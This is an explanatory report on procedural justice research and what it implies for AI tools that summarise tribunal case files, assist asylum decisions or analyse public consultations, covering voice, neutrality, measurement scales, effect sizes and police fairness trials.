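# Procedural justice as a standard for AI systems that combine opinions or decide disputes

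## What is procedural justice, and which AI systems does it concern?

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, while distributive justice is the fairness of who gets what. A decision can be fair in one sense but not the other. For example, a judge may hear both sides carefully and still get the answer wrong, and a coin toss may get it right. Psychologists have studied procedural justice since the 1970s, mostly in courts, police encounters and workplaces. Their best-known claim is that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. Tyler and Meares (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, go further, arguing that procedure matters more to the public than whether people agree with a decision or consider it substantively fair. This research developed around human authorities, but AI systems now do some of the same work.

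In an imagined case, a woman in England appeals to a tribunal after the government refuses her a disability benefit. Her case file runs to 400 pages and includes a letter in which her sister describes what a bad day looks like. An AI tool condenses the file to six pages, the judge prepares from that summary, and the woman loses. The written decision discusses the medical reports but never mentions the letter. She asks whether anyone heard her. The decision may be legally correct, but her complaint is about the procedure.

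The appellant is invented, but tribunals already use tools of this kind. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a judge disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the parties' documents. *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, identifies this as the first reported decision in England and Wales in which a judge confirmed using Microsoft's Copilot. The case was an easy one for this use of AI. It concerned the disclosure of tax documents, there was no hearing, nobody's honesty was in question, and the appellants won part of what they wanted. The judge checked the summaries and treated them as first drafts. Immigration appeals are harder, but according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, judges in those cases have also been trained to use Copilot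 to outline cases and summarise bundles, and have been told not to use it for analysis.

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges "must always read the underlying documents" but do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. The woman's judge should therefore have read the sister's letter, but need not tell the woman that a machine summarised it first.

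### The elements of a fair procedure

In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler describes the psychology of procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. He divides these evaluations into voice and neutrality, which concern how the authority makes its decision, and respect and trust, which concern how it treats the person. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* recommends the same four elements to judges.

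Voice is the chance to state one's views or one's case to whoever decides, before the decision. Researchers distinguish process control, which is control over what is presented to the decider, from decision control, which is control over the outcome. A litigant normally has a good deal of process control and no decision control. The woman exercised process control when she chose what went into her bundle. A summary of the bundle then went to the judge. If the summary left out the letter and the judge relied on it, she lost some of that control after she had used it, and without knowing.

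Neutrality means deciding by consistent rules and facts, without bias. Respect means treating people in a way that acknowledges their dignity and standing. Organisational psychologists who study fairness at work call the fairness of such treatment interpersonal justice.

Trustworthy motives are harder to observe. People infer whether an authority is sincere and trying to do right by them from small signs, such as whether the judge looked up from the papers. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, a study of public opinion about American courts, found that views about whether judges were trustworthy and felt concern for members of the public shaped the courts' standing more strongly than views about voice and neutrality did. This matters for AI because it is unclear what motives people could attribute to a summarising tool, or whether they would instead consider the motives of the institution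 that installed it.

Explanation means telling the people affected how and why the authority reached its decision. It is not one of Tyler's four elements, but it supports all of them. If the judge's reasons dealt with the sister's letter, the woman would see that the judge had received her evidence (voice) and which rule the judge applied to it (neutrality). Taking the trouble to give reasons also expresses respect and suggests good faith. Organisational psychologists count explanation separately and call its adequacy informational justice. The separate label is useful with AI because a system can produce a fluent explanation even when the other elements are missing.

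Legitimacy has two meanings in this literature. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. Normative legitimacy is the authority's actual entitlement to decide, whatever people believe. A tribunal with courteous clerks and well-written letters might have perceived legitimacy even if nobody read the case documents, and a scrupulous tribunal might lack it because of hostile press coverage. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. In a podcast interview for the University of Virginia School of Law, Tyler stressed that the psychological account "is not a normative model". Whether an authority gains any actual entitlement to decide because people see its procedure as fair is a disputed question for philosophers and lawyers as much as for psychologists.

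### Deciding cases and combining opinions

AI systems raise questions of procedural justice in two jobs, adjudication and aggregation. A system adjudicates when it decides, or helps someone decide, a case about a particular person or post. It aggregates when it turns many people's views into a summary, a ranking or a decision.

British asylum decisions are a current example of adjudication. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every decision. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches and summarises policy and country information. An official still makes the decision. Sargeant reports that about 9% of outputs in the pilot were inaccurate, and that the Home Office published nothing on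 how applicants experienced the process. Open Rights Group found higher error rates in later spot checks of the interview summaries, and found that the department's subject experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Applicants do not learn that AI summarised their interview, and the group's *Digital Privacy* page adds that they cannot see or correct the summary.

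Social media platforms also adjudicate when their software removes a post and notifies its author, but many AI systems used in courts do not adjudicate. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) compare Brazil, China and the United States, and distinguish core judicial functions from court management and dealings with the public. A program that schedules hearings may affect how long people wait, but it takes no part in judging their cases.

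One system that aggregates opinions is Consult, which the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built to analyse public consultations. A language model reads the free-text answers and proposes a list of themes, officials review the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Ministers and officials work from a table of the themes and the number of answers assigned to each. The Scottish Government used Consult in 2025 on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Other systems draft a single statement that a divided group might endorse.

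People affected by these two jobs can fairly demand different things. An asylum applicant is entitled to an answer to her own case. If the summary of her interview omits the one fact on which her claim depends, the tool's accuracy on most other interviews does not help her. A respondent to a government consultation has no such entitlement, because she is one of many people whose views count equally. If 2,000 people respond, she has one 2,000th of the influence, and the government may do the opposite of what she asked without wronging her. But she can reasonably expect her answer to have the same chance as anyone else's of affecting the summary.

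Fairness therefore requires different things in a tribunal and a consultation. In a tribunal, neutrality means treating like cases alike. In a consultation, it requires the model, among other things, to give a clumsy two-line answer the same weight as a polished one from a trade association. An explanation to a litigant must address her arguments, whereas a consultation respondent might be satisfied with an account of the method and a note of where her answer went. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a consultation. An applicant may discover that a fact is missing when she reads the refusal, and she can appeal, but a respondent whose unusual view was absorbed into a broad theme will probably never find out.

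Some decisions involve both combining opinions and settling a dispute. When a council consults on a planning application, 500 residents may send general opinions about traffic, while a neighbour whose only window would lose its light sends something closer to a litigant's case. A tool that sorts all 501 letters into themes treats her as just another participant in the consultation, although she has some of the claims of a litigant.

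Losers' consent is the acceptance of a collective decision by those who wanted a different one. It is the equivalent, for aggregation, of a losing appellant's willingness to abide by the ruling. Pseudo-voice, which critics also call voice theatre, is a chance to speak that organisers present as able to affect the decision when it cannot. It can occur in deciding disputes, as when a hearing takes place after the judge has made up her mind, and in aggregation, as when nobody will read the results of a consultation.

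### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is an attitude, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published the most influential one in 2001. It has 20 items in four groups (procedural, distributive, interpersonal and informational justice), and researchers change the wording to suit the setting. The items below paraphrase some of Colquitt's for a tribunal.

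| What the item measures | Sample item | Group in Colquitt's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could you express your views during the procedure? | Procedural |
| Influence on the result | Did you have influence over the decision? | Procedural |
| Neutrality | Was the procedure free of bias? | Procedural |
| Respect | Did the judge treat you with dignity? | Interpersonal |
| Explanation | Did the judge explain the procedure thoroughly? | Informational |
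| Fairness of the result | Was the decision justified, given your circumstances? | Distributive |

Colquitt's respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("to a small extent") to 5 ("to a large extent"). Many later studies, including many on AI, use a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 usually means strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement. Researchers average each person's answers within a group of items, then compare the averages of different sets of people. Colquitt's scale has no separate group of items for trustworthy motives, but surveys about courts and police cover them with statements such as "the judge tried to do what was right for me".

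The procedural group combines items that can vary independently. A person might feel fully heard by a judge she thinks is biased, and averaging her two answers would give a score near the midpoint that hides both opinions. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tested the scale in a public-sector setting using factor analysis, which finds items that people tend to answer alike. Their results supported the four groups and gave some evidence that the voice items form a fifth. A separate voice score would therefore be useful for AI systems that take in people's statements.

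Colquitt, Long, Rodell and colleagues (2015) examined a different weakness, which affects questionnaires that measure only how far an authority kept the rules of fair treatment. Scholars had often suggested, but rarely tested, that people hardly notice fairness until something goes wrong. If that is true, these questionnaires miss part of what people react to, and they should also measure whether the authority broke the rules.

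Studies also use different labels. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) draws on work that separates informational and procedural fairness from "overall" fairness, a general verdict on whether the decision was appropriate. Some experiments on algorithms ask only about overall fairness, often in a single question. The answer may reflect the result as much as the procedure, so a low score from people who lost is weak evidence about procedural justice.

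### Vignettes, field trials and effect sizes

Most of the evidence on AI comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate randomly varied descriptions of a case they have not lived through. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues, whose 2025 work Sargeant reviews, ran one with 1,186 UK respondents. Each read about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals, either with or without an AI summary of the case documents. Those who read about the AI rated the process as less fair, and because the versions were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. Sargeant cautions that such studies reveal predispositions and cannot show with confidence how people will feel in a real process with real consequences. Her review found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

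In a field trial, an authority changes how it treats some real people, chosen at random. A police force might give officers a script for some roadside stops but not others, then survey the drivers. Field trials can also track behaviour, such as whether people pay a fine. They are expensive, though, and unlike vignettes, they can fail because officers skip the script or most drivers throw the survey away. Laboratory experiments fall between vignettes and field trials. Participants experience a real decision, but usually a small one, over a few pounds or a place in a game.

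To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The usual effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people who read about a human judge rate the procedure 4.8 out of 7 on average, people who read about an AI judge rate it 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *d* is the difference of 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 66% of the human-judge group gave a rating above the AI group's average, and about 34% gave one below it. If the two groups' averages were the same, each figure would be 50%. By a convention that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed, a *d*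 of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are rough, and a small effect may matter a good deal to a court system that handles a million cases a year.

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one as large. Unlike the size of an effect, significance depends heavily on the number of participants. With about 600 people in each group, the margin of error on *d* is roughly ±0.11, so a study will detect even a small effect. With 50 in each group, the margin is about ±0.39, and a study can easily miss an effect of 0.3.

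Other studies report the percentage of people who agree that a procedure was fair. Percentages are easier to understand but harder to compare, because the same shift in average opinion moves more people from "neutral" to "agree" when many of them start near the line between the two.

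## Why do people accept unwelcome decisions from a procedure they think fair?

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a decision when they had a voice in it, and named this the fair process effect. Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, call the effect of voice very robust, but note that scholars have long debated its cause.

The debate matters for AI because the rival explanations differ on what a hearing gives the person who speaks. If it gives her influence over the result, a machine might offer the same. If it shows her that the authority regards her as a full member of the community, a machine may be a poor substitute for a judge. If it mainly gives her evidence about an authority she cannot otherwise assess, its value depends on how much she already knows about that authority.

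### Control over what the judge hears

In *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* (1975), the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported laboratory experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial hearings. In an adversarial hearing, as in English and American courts, each side has a lawyer who gathers and presents its evidence. In the experiments' inquisitorial hearings, the court controlled the inquiry. A third party gave the verdict in both kinds of hearing, so the disputants never had decision control, but they had much more process control in the adversarial hearings.

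Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977) describes an experiment in which participants faced a charge of illegal business espionage. The researchers led some participants to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. This design separated the effect of the procedure from the effects of the verdict and of what people thought they deserved. Both the participants and a group of observers favoured the adversarial trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) trace the psychological study of procedural justice to these researchers' discovery that people think a procedure fairer if it lets them argue their case, even when they do badly under it.

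A further experiment tested three features of the adversarial hearing: a second lawyer, a lawyer who takes the client's side, and the client's choice of lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but only the second lawyer made a difference to observers. This is a reason for caution about vignette experiments on AI, because someone who reads about a case is closer to an observer than to a litigant.

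Thibaut and Walker explained these preferences by the results that people hoped to get. Bobocel and Gosse trace this explanation to theories in which outcomes are the main source of satisfaction. A litigant cannot control the verdict, but she knows her own case. If she controls the evidence, she can make sure that the judge has what he needs to reach a fair result. Process control therefore gives her indirect control over the outcome. Researchers call this the instrumental account because it treats a fair procedure as a means to a fair result.

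One of the experiments suggests that people would be right to see adversarial hearings this way. At least in the laboratory, the procedure they preferred also protected them better against a prejudiced judge. Participants acting as judges heard 50 short statements of fact, half of them favourable to the defendant. The researchers had first biased some judges by reading them a run of similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. This bias affected verdicts more when a single presenter gave all the facts than when a prosecutor and a defender gave half each.

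In a 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker limited their case for the adversarial hearing by distinguishing disputes about truth, such as a disagreement between two chemists over the structure of a compound, from disputes about who should get what. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they matched the first kind to inquisitorial hearings, which put truth first, and the second to adversarial hearings, which put justice between the parties first. Most court cases involve both. A benefits appeal, for example, depends on a medical fact, but the appellant also has money at stake. Sevier adds that nobody had directly tested whether the public sees legal disputes in these terms.

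Diamond and Zeisel had two main objections to the experiments. The participants were college students, who may be less willing than other adults to leave a decision to someone else, and the inquisitorial hearing was close to a parody. In some versions, the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped when he thought he knew enough. In real French and German courts, lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can ask questions after the judge has finished. Students from France and Germany also preferred the adversarial version, but their own courts' procedure was not one of the options.

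These objections weaken the case for Anglo-American trials more than the claim about process control. The experiments show that people prefer a lot of process control to almost none. An automated system that decides from records it collected itself, without asking the person anything, gives her about as little process control as the laboratory judge did. One result fits the account less well. Thibaut and Walker expected participants to feel less in control when the judge in an adversarial hearing was very active, but his activity made no difference to how just participants thought the procedure was.

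### Leventhal's six criteria

At about the same time, the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal was studying how people share out rewards such as pay. In a 1980 chapter he proposed six criteria people might use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The table explains each criterion and shows how it applies to an office that decides disability benefit claims.

| Criterion | What it requires | What would break it in a benefits office |
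|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, at all times | One assessor allows late evidence and another refuses it |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decider | The assessor earns a bonus for each refusal |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | The assessor relies on a medical report that is five years old |
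| Correctability | A way to change or reverse wrong decisions | Nobody will reconsider a refusal |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | The form has no space for conditions that vary from day to day |
| Ethicality | Respect for the moral standards of the people affected | The office films claimants secretly |

Most researchers treat voice as part of representativeness, one of Leventhal's criteria, because people who can speak can make their concerns known. Leventhal agreed with Thibaut and Walker that people want fair procedures because these make fair results more likely, so his theory is also instrumental. But he thought more things could make a procedure fair. Someone who never speaks to the decider could still think well of a procedure if it was consistent and its decisions were easy to appeal.

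Leventhal's list was mostly informed speculation, and later research supported it in part. When Jerald Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, they mentioned consistent standards and the chance to appeal, as Leventhal would have expected, but also two-way communication, which is not on his list. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), a study of Australian nursing home inspections, found that chief executives' answers about consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality could form a single measure, but that their answers about accuracy did not fit it. Only control was significantly associated with later changes in compliance. Homes whose executives felt they had some control over the enforcement process improved more. This result favours Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control.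 However, the executives were professionals negotiating with a regulator, a very different position from that of a claimant with one case.

### What treatment tells people about their standing

Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation, the group-value model, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They thought self-interest could not account for all the findings, and they drew on social identity theory, which holds that people's views of themselves depend partly on the groups they belong to. A judge, police officer or manager acts for such a group. People learn whether the group regards them as members in good standing from whether the authority listens to them and treats them politely.

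The model explains why a loser might accept a decision. A woman who loses her appeal after a respectful hearing has lost money, but the hearing has confirmed her standing. If the hearing is dismissive, she loses standing as well as money. Voice therefore has value even when it does not influence the result. Lind and Tyler kept the instrumental account as well, and thought that both processes probably operate together.

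In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended the idea into the relational model, which explains how authorities gain legitimacy. Later studies used three of Tyler's four elements (neutrality, trust and respect) as relational criteria. These helped to predict how people rated the police and political leaders, even after accounting for the outcomes people received and the control they had. In an early study of encounters with the police, Tyler and Folger (1980) found that, whatever the result, people's satisfaction depended heavily on whether officers had recognised their right to call on the police and be taken seriously.

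Lind and Tyler also expected people's satisfaction with a particular decision to depend mostly on its outcome, and their loyalty to the institution to depend mostly on how it reaches decisions. Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky confirmed this in a 1989 study of employees who had just received a pay rise. The employees' views of distributive justice better predicted their satisfaction with the rise, while their views of procedural justice better predicted their trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company. Someone who loses an appeal may therefore remain convinced that the tribunal was wrong about her but still be willing to obey it and use it again.

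Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who like an authority may rate it highly on everything. Experiments test the explanation more directly. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2002), in *Procedural justice and status*, reasoned that if people treat procedure as a message about their standing, they should react to it more strongly when they are thinking about status. They reminded some participants, but not others, of the general idea of status. The fairness of the procedure had a larger effect on how the reminded participants rated their treatment. The instrumental account does not obviously explain this, because thinking about status does not make a hearing more useful for winning.

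Lind and colleagues also tested the relational model in several cultures and in conflicts between two people. Their results suggested that the same basic processes operate in those settings too.

### Speaking after the decision

In an ordinary hearing, a judge who lets a litigant speak gives her a chance to change the result and also shows her respect. Either could explain why she thinks the procedure is fair. To separate the two, an experimenter has to let people speak after it is too late to change the result.

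In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had undergraduates draw up class timetables, with a target set by an experimenter. One group could give their views on the target before the experimenter set it. Another group heard the target first, learned that it would not change, and only then could comment. A third group could not comment at all. All three groups then rated the fairness of the procedure.

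Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, and students who could not speak gave the lowest. Those who spoke after the decision came in between, significantly different from both. If people valued voice only for its influence, speaking afterwards should have seemed no fairer than silence, and if they valued it only as a sign of respect, it should have seemed as fair as speaking beforehand, provided that the experimenter listened equally well. How much control the students felt they had explained part of the benefit of voice but not all of it.

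The difference between speaking before the decision and speaking after it fits the instrumental account, since timing should matter only if influence matters. The difference between speaking afterwards and not speaking at all must have another cause. Respect is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The students may simply have liked airing a complaint, or hoped that the experimenter would remember their comments when setting a later target. The stakes were also low, and the experimenter told the students openly that the target would not change. People who discover that a hearing was only for show may react much worse.

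A later article, *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, defends the instrumental account. It disputes research that had dismissed people's expectations about outcomes as a cause of the effect, and reports that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want. Part of what looks like appreciation of respect may therefore be optimism about the result. This is a good objection to studies in which people speak before a decision and rate the procedure before they know the outcome. It is weaker against the 1990 experiment, because the students who spoke after the decision already knew the target, although some of them may not have believed it was final.

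Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) add a moral explanation to the instrumental and relational ones. They propose that people may care about fairness because they think it is right. This would help explain why Thibaut and Walker's observers, who had nothing to gain and no standing at stake, also favoured the adversarial trial. Cropanzano and colleagues link each explanation to a different human need, so evidence for one does not count against the others.

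### Procedure as a substitute for missing information

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind and the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos developed from the 1990s, holds that people use how an authority treats them as a shortcut, or heuristic, for judging both the authority and its decision. People who submit to an authority risk exploitation, so they want to know whether they can trust it, but they rarely have good evidence. They also find it hard to tell whether the decision was right, because they don't know how the authority treated similar cases. But they do know whether the official listened and was polite, and they usually know this before they learn the decision.

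The theory implies that procedure should matter less when people have better information. Van den Bos, Lind, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke tested this in 1997 by telling only some participants what another participant had received. Participants who were not told judged their own outcome largely by whether the procedure had been fair, while those who were told compared the two outcomes, and the procedure had much less effect on their judgment.

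In *When do we need procedural fairness?*, Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) found that people who had no information about whether an authority was trustworthy reacted more favourably to its decisions when the procedure was fair. The procedure made less difference to people who already knew whether they could trust the authority. This was true whether its reputation was good or bad, because people who are already sure whether an official is honest learn little from how he treats them.

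Van den Bos later broadened the theory to cover uncertainty in general. In three experiments in *Uncertainty management* (2001), he asked some participants two questions about their thoughts and feelings when they are uncertain. These participants then had stronger emotional reactions to fair and unfair treatment than the others did. Since the questions were about uncertainty in general, the results suggest that fair treatment reassures people as well as informing them about a particular authority.

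Hulst, Van den Bos and colleagues (*On why procedural justice matters in court hearings*, 2017) ran two randomised experiments with real litigants, based on the view that people at a hearing are trying to make sense of what is happening to them. The researchers put some litigants in a less inhibited frame of mind, expecting this to interrupt that effort. Among those litigants, perceived procedural justice was less strongly linked to trust in the judge. This is indirect evidence for the view, since inhibition may affect much else about how a person behaves in court.

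Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind (2014), in *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens' Reactions to Government*, studied a Dutch programme in which officials telephoned people who had filed an objection or a complaint, or who were about to receive a refusal. People who felt more fairly treated during the call were more satisfied with the outcome and trusted the government more. The association was stronger among people who thought the decision went against them. Van den Bos and colleagues argue that most citizens cannot work out whether they qualify for a licence or a benefit, so they judge the decision by the conversation. But participants gave their ratings afterwards, so some may have rated the official highly because the call had solved their problem.

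Psychologists had already found that procedure often matters more to losers than to winners. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argued that researchers should never study procedure and outcome separately, because the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is. Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos, with colleagues, later found in three studies that this pattern depends on trust. Among people who trusted the authority, fairness mattered more to losers, who reacted especially badly if the procedure was also unfair. Among people who distrusted it, fairness mattered more to winners, who reacted especially well if the procedure was also fair.

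### What the explanations predict for a machine

None of these theorists had AI in mind, but each explanation has consequences for it. The clearest way to compare the explanations is by the benefit of a hearing, meaning the average fairness rating from people who had one minus the average from people who did not. Suppose a hearing before a human judge raises the average from 3.8 to 5.0 on a scale of 1 to 7, and a hearing before a machine raises it from 3.2 to 4.4. People rate the machine lower with or without a hearing, but the hearing adds 1.2 points in both cases. A study that compared only the two hearings would show a gap of 0.6, but not whether people valued the machine's hearing any less.

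On the instrumental account, a machine should provide the same benefit as a human, despite its lack of feelings, if it takes in what people say and their words can change the result. A system that took in every page of a 400-page file might do better than a tired judge who skimmed it, as long as people believed the system had taken in the whole file. A summarising tool that drops a letter from the file would do worse, for the same reason that a careless clerk would. People should also accept machines more readily in disputes about facts, such as whether a payment arrived on time, than in disputes about what someone deserves. A chance to address the machine after its decision is final should bring no benefit.

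The relational account predicts that people benefit less from a hearing before a machine, however accurate the machine is. On this account, a hearing confirms someone's standing because a representative of her group takes the trouble to listen, and a machine does not belong to the group. The clearest test would repeat the 1990 experiment with a human in charge for some participants and a machine for others. If speaking after the decision raised fairness ratings only when a human was in charge, influence over the decision could not explain the difference.

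However, people may judge the institution that uses the machine rather than the machine itself. A claimant might conclude that the benefits office does not think her worth an official's time, which would make a hearing by machine worse than neutral. Or she might see the machine as representing the office, much like a printed form or a recorded message, and judge the office by whether it designed the process with care. The relational account does not predict which will happen, but it implies that the same software could have different effects in an institution that people feel part of and in one that already treats them as outsiders.

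Fairness heuristic theory predicts that procedure will matter most where people understand the AI least. Few claimants know how a model reaches its output, how often it is wrong or what it decided in similar cases, so they should judge it largely by whether it let them speak and gave reasons. The benefit of a hearing could then be larger with a machine than with a judge, the opposite of the relational prediction. That benefit should shrink as people learn about the system, for example from published error rates, and should be small among people who have already decided that AI is biased or reliable.

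If people distrust an AI system and react to it as they do to a distrusted human authority, the findings of Bianchi and colleagues imply that a fair procedure will mainly improve the opinions of those who win. The losers, whose acceptance the system most needs, would be harder to persuade.

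## Does fair treatment by real courts and police change attitudes and behaviour?

Many of the experiments behind these explanations used students and small stakes. Police and courts are a harder test because they can arrest and imprison people, and because most people have an opinion of them before any encounter. Tyler's account of legal authority links three outcomes. Fair treatment should lead people to rate an encounter as fair, which should lead them to see the police or courts as legitimate, which should make them more likely to obey the law. Each outcome can occur without the next. For example, a driver may think a traffic stop was fair but still distrust the police, and a driver who trusts them may still speed.

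### What surveys can establish

Tyler's main evidence, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), came from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked what they thought of the police and courts, and how often they broke six laws, including those on speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who saw these authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts between the two interviews, views of the authorities' legitimacy changed in line with how fair they thought the procedure was.

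Jonathan Casper, Tyler and Bonnie Fisher (1988) asked whether procedure still mattered when people had much more to lose. They interviewed men charged with felonies, the more serious class of American crimes. The severity of the sentence did not fully explain how satisfied the defendants were with their treatment. How fair they thought the procedure was and how fair they thought the sentence was each contributed separately.

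These studies show that perceived fairness, legitimacy and obedience tend to go together. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, the criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020) argue that nobody has shown that perceived fairness causes legitimacy or that legitimacy causes obedience. They think people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community, cultural and historical influences, and that one or two encounters add little. The same influences could affect whether people obey the law.

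In an invented example, half of 1,000 drivers grew up in families that trusted the police. In this half, 80% call their last traffic stop fair and 90% keep to the speed limit. In the other half, 40% call the stop fair and 60% keep to the limit. Within each half, what drivers thought of the stop makes no difference to how they drive. Overall, 600 drivers call the stop fair, and 480 of them (80%) keep to the limit. Of the 400 who call it unfair, only 270 (about 68%) do. A researcher who surveyed these drivers would find that those who felt fairly treated were more law-abiding, and could wrongly conclude that the stop had changed their driving.

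Interviewing the same people twice, as Tyler did, reduces this problem because a person's upbringing does not change between interviews. But someone losing faith in the police for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news, may describe an ordinary stop more harshly. Tyler's respondents also reported their own offences, so people who wanted to seem respectable may have both praised the police and concealed offences such as speeding.

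Nagin and Telep first argued in 2017 that it was premature to apply procedural justice to policing without more definitive causal studies. Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from several fields were enough to proceed with reform (summarised in *Recent publications on procedural fairness*, 2017). Experiments in other fields show that fair treatment can change how people judge a decision, but not that a police force can win over people who have known it all their lives. Thacher similarly writes in *The limits of procedural justice* that three decades of research have linked perceived fairness to legitimacy, but that there is little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially improve public cooperation. Randomised trials can directly test whether such efforts work.

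### Ratings of the encounter

Police in Queensland, Australia, stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. Researchers randomly assigned 60 of these roadside operations to the usual procedure or to a script based on procedural justice (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012, *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*). The usual encounter lasted 20 seconds on average, and the officer said little except how to blow into the breathalyser (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). Officers with the script explained the operation, told drivers about road deaths and invited questions. They also gave each driver a newsletter and thanked them for something they had done right, such as wearing a seat belt.

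Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police by 0.18 of a standard deviation, which means that about 57% of them were more satisfied than the average driver in the other group, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. They were also 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. The trial covered more than 20,000 encounters, but only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. Drivers annoyed by the longer stop may have thrown it away, which would make the script look more effective than it was. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports that a later analysis suggested the results would hold under a moderate bias of this kind.

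MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the experiment in Scotland during a road safety campaign over Christmas 2013. They put the country's 20 road policing units into matched pairs, and one unit in each pair adopted the new approach. Officers objected to a fixed script, so the researchers worked with them on a leaflet for drivers and a list of key messages that officers could put in their own words. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change and compared the trends in the two groups.

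Drivers' ratings of the encounter improved over the period in the units that carried on as usual but not in the units that used the messages. Compared with usual practice, the new approach therefore seemed to make drivers think less of the procedure and feel less satisfied, which was the opposite of the effect hoped for.

MacQueen and Bradford offer several possible reasons:

- Scottish officers already explained the stop and tried to build rapport, so there was less to improve than in Queensland. On every question about the encounter, at least 80% of drivers gave a favourable answer.
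- The additions may have made stops longer, and drivers dislike delay.
- Officers trying to remember the messages may have sounded as if they were reading from a form.
- Officers who knew they were in an experiment may have felt pressure to perform.

The trial did not measure the length of stops or how officers spoke, so it cannot distinguish between these reasons. The approach may not have done any harm. The differences were significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. Only 816 drivers replied, 6.6% of those who received a questionnaire, and two of the comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. It is safer to conclude that adding the right words to encounters that were already civil brought no benefit. This finding is relevant to automated systems because somebody has to write their polite phrases in advance.

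The central claim of procedural justice theory is about people who receive an unfavourable decision, and both trials provide little evidence about them. Most drivers pass a random breath test, and very few of the Scottish stops involved a possible crime.

Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate than any one trial. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports the results of a systematic review of 28 studies of police programmes using at least one principle of procedural justice. The results are odds ratios. If half the people in a comparison group give a favourable answer, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that 60% of people in the programme do. The last column of the table gives each ratio as Cohen's *d*, calculated by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by √3/π (about 0.55).

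| Outcome | Number of evaluations | Odds ratio | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Satisfaction and confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 (not significant) | 0.25 |

There is fairly good evidence that deliberate efforts to treat people fairly improve how they rate the police slightly, on average. The improvement of 0.18 in Queensland is typical. The effect probably depends on how abrupt police encounters ordinarily are.

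### Whether training makes officers fairer

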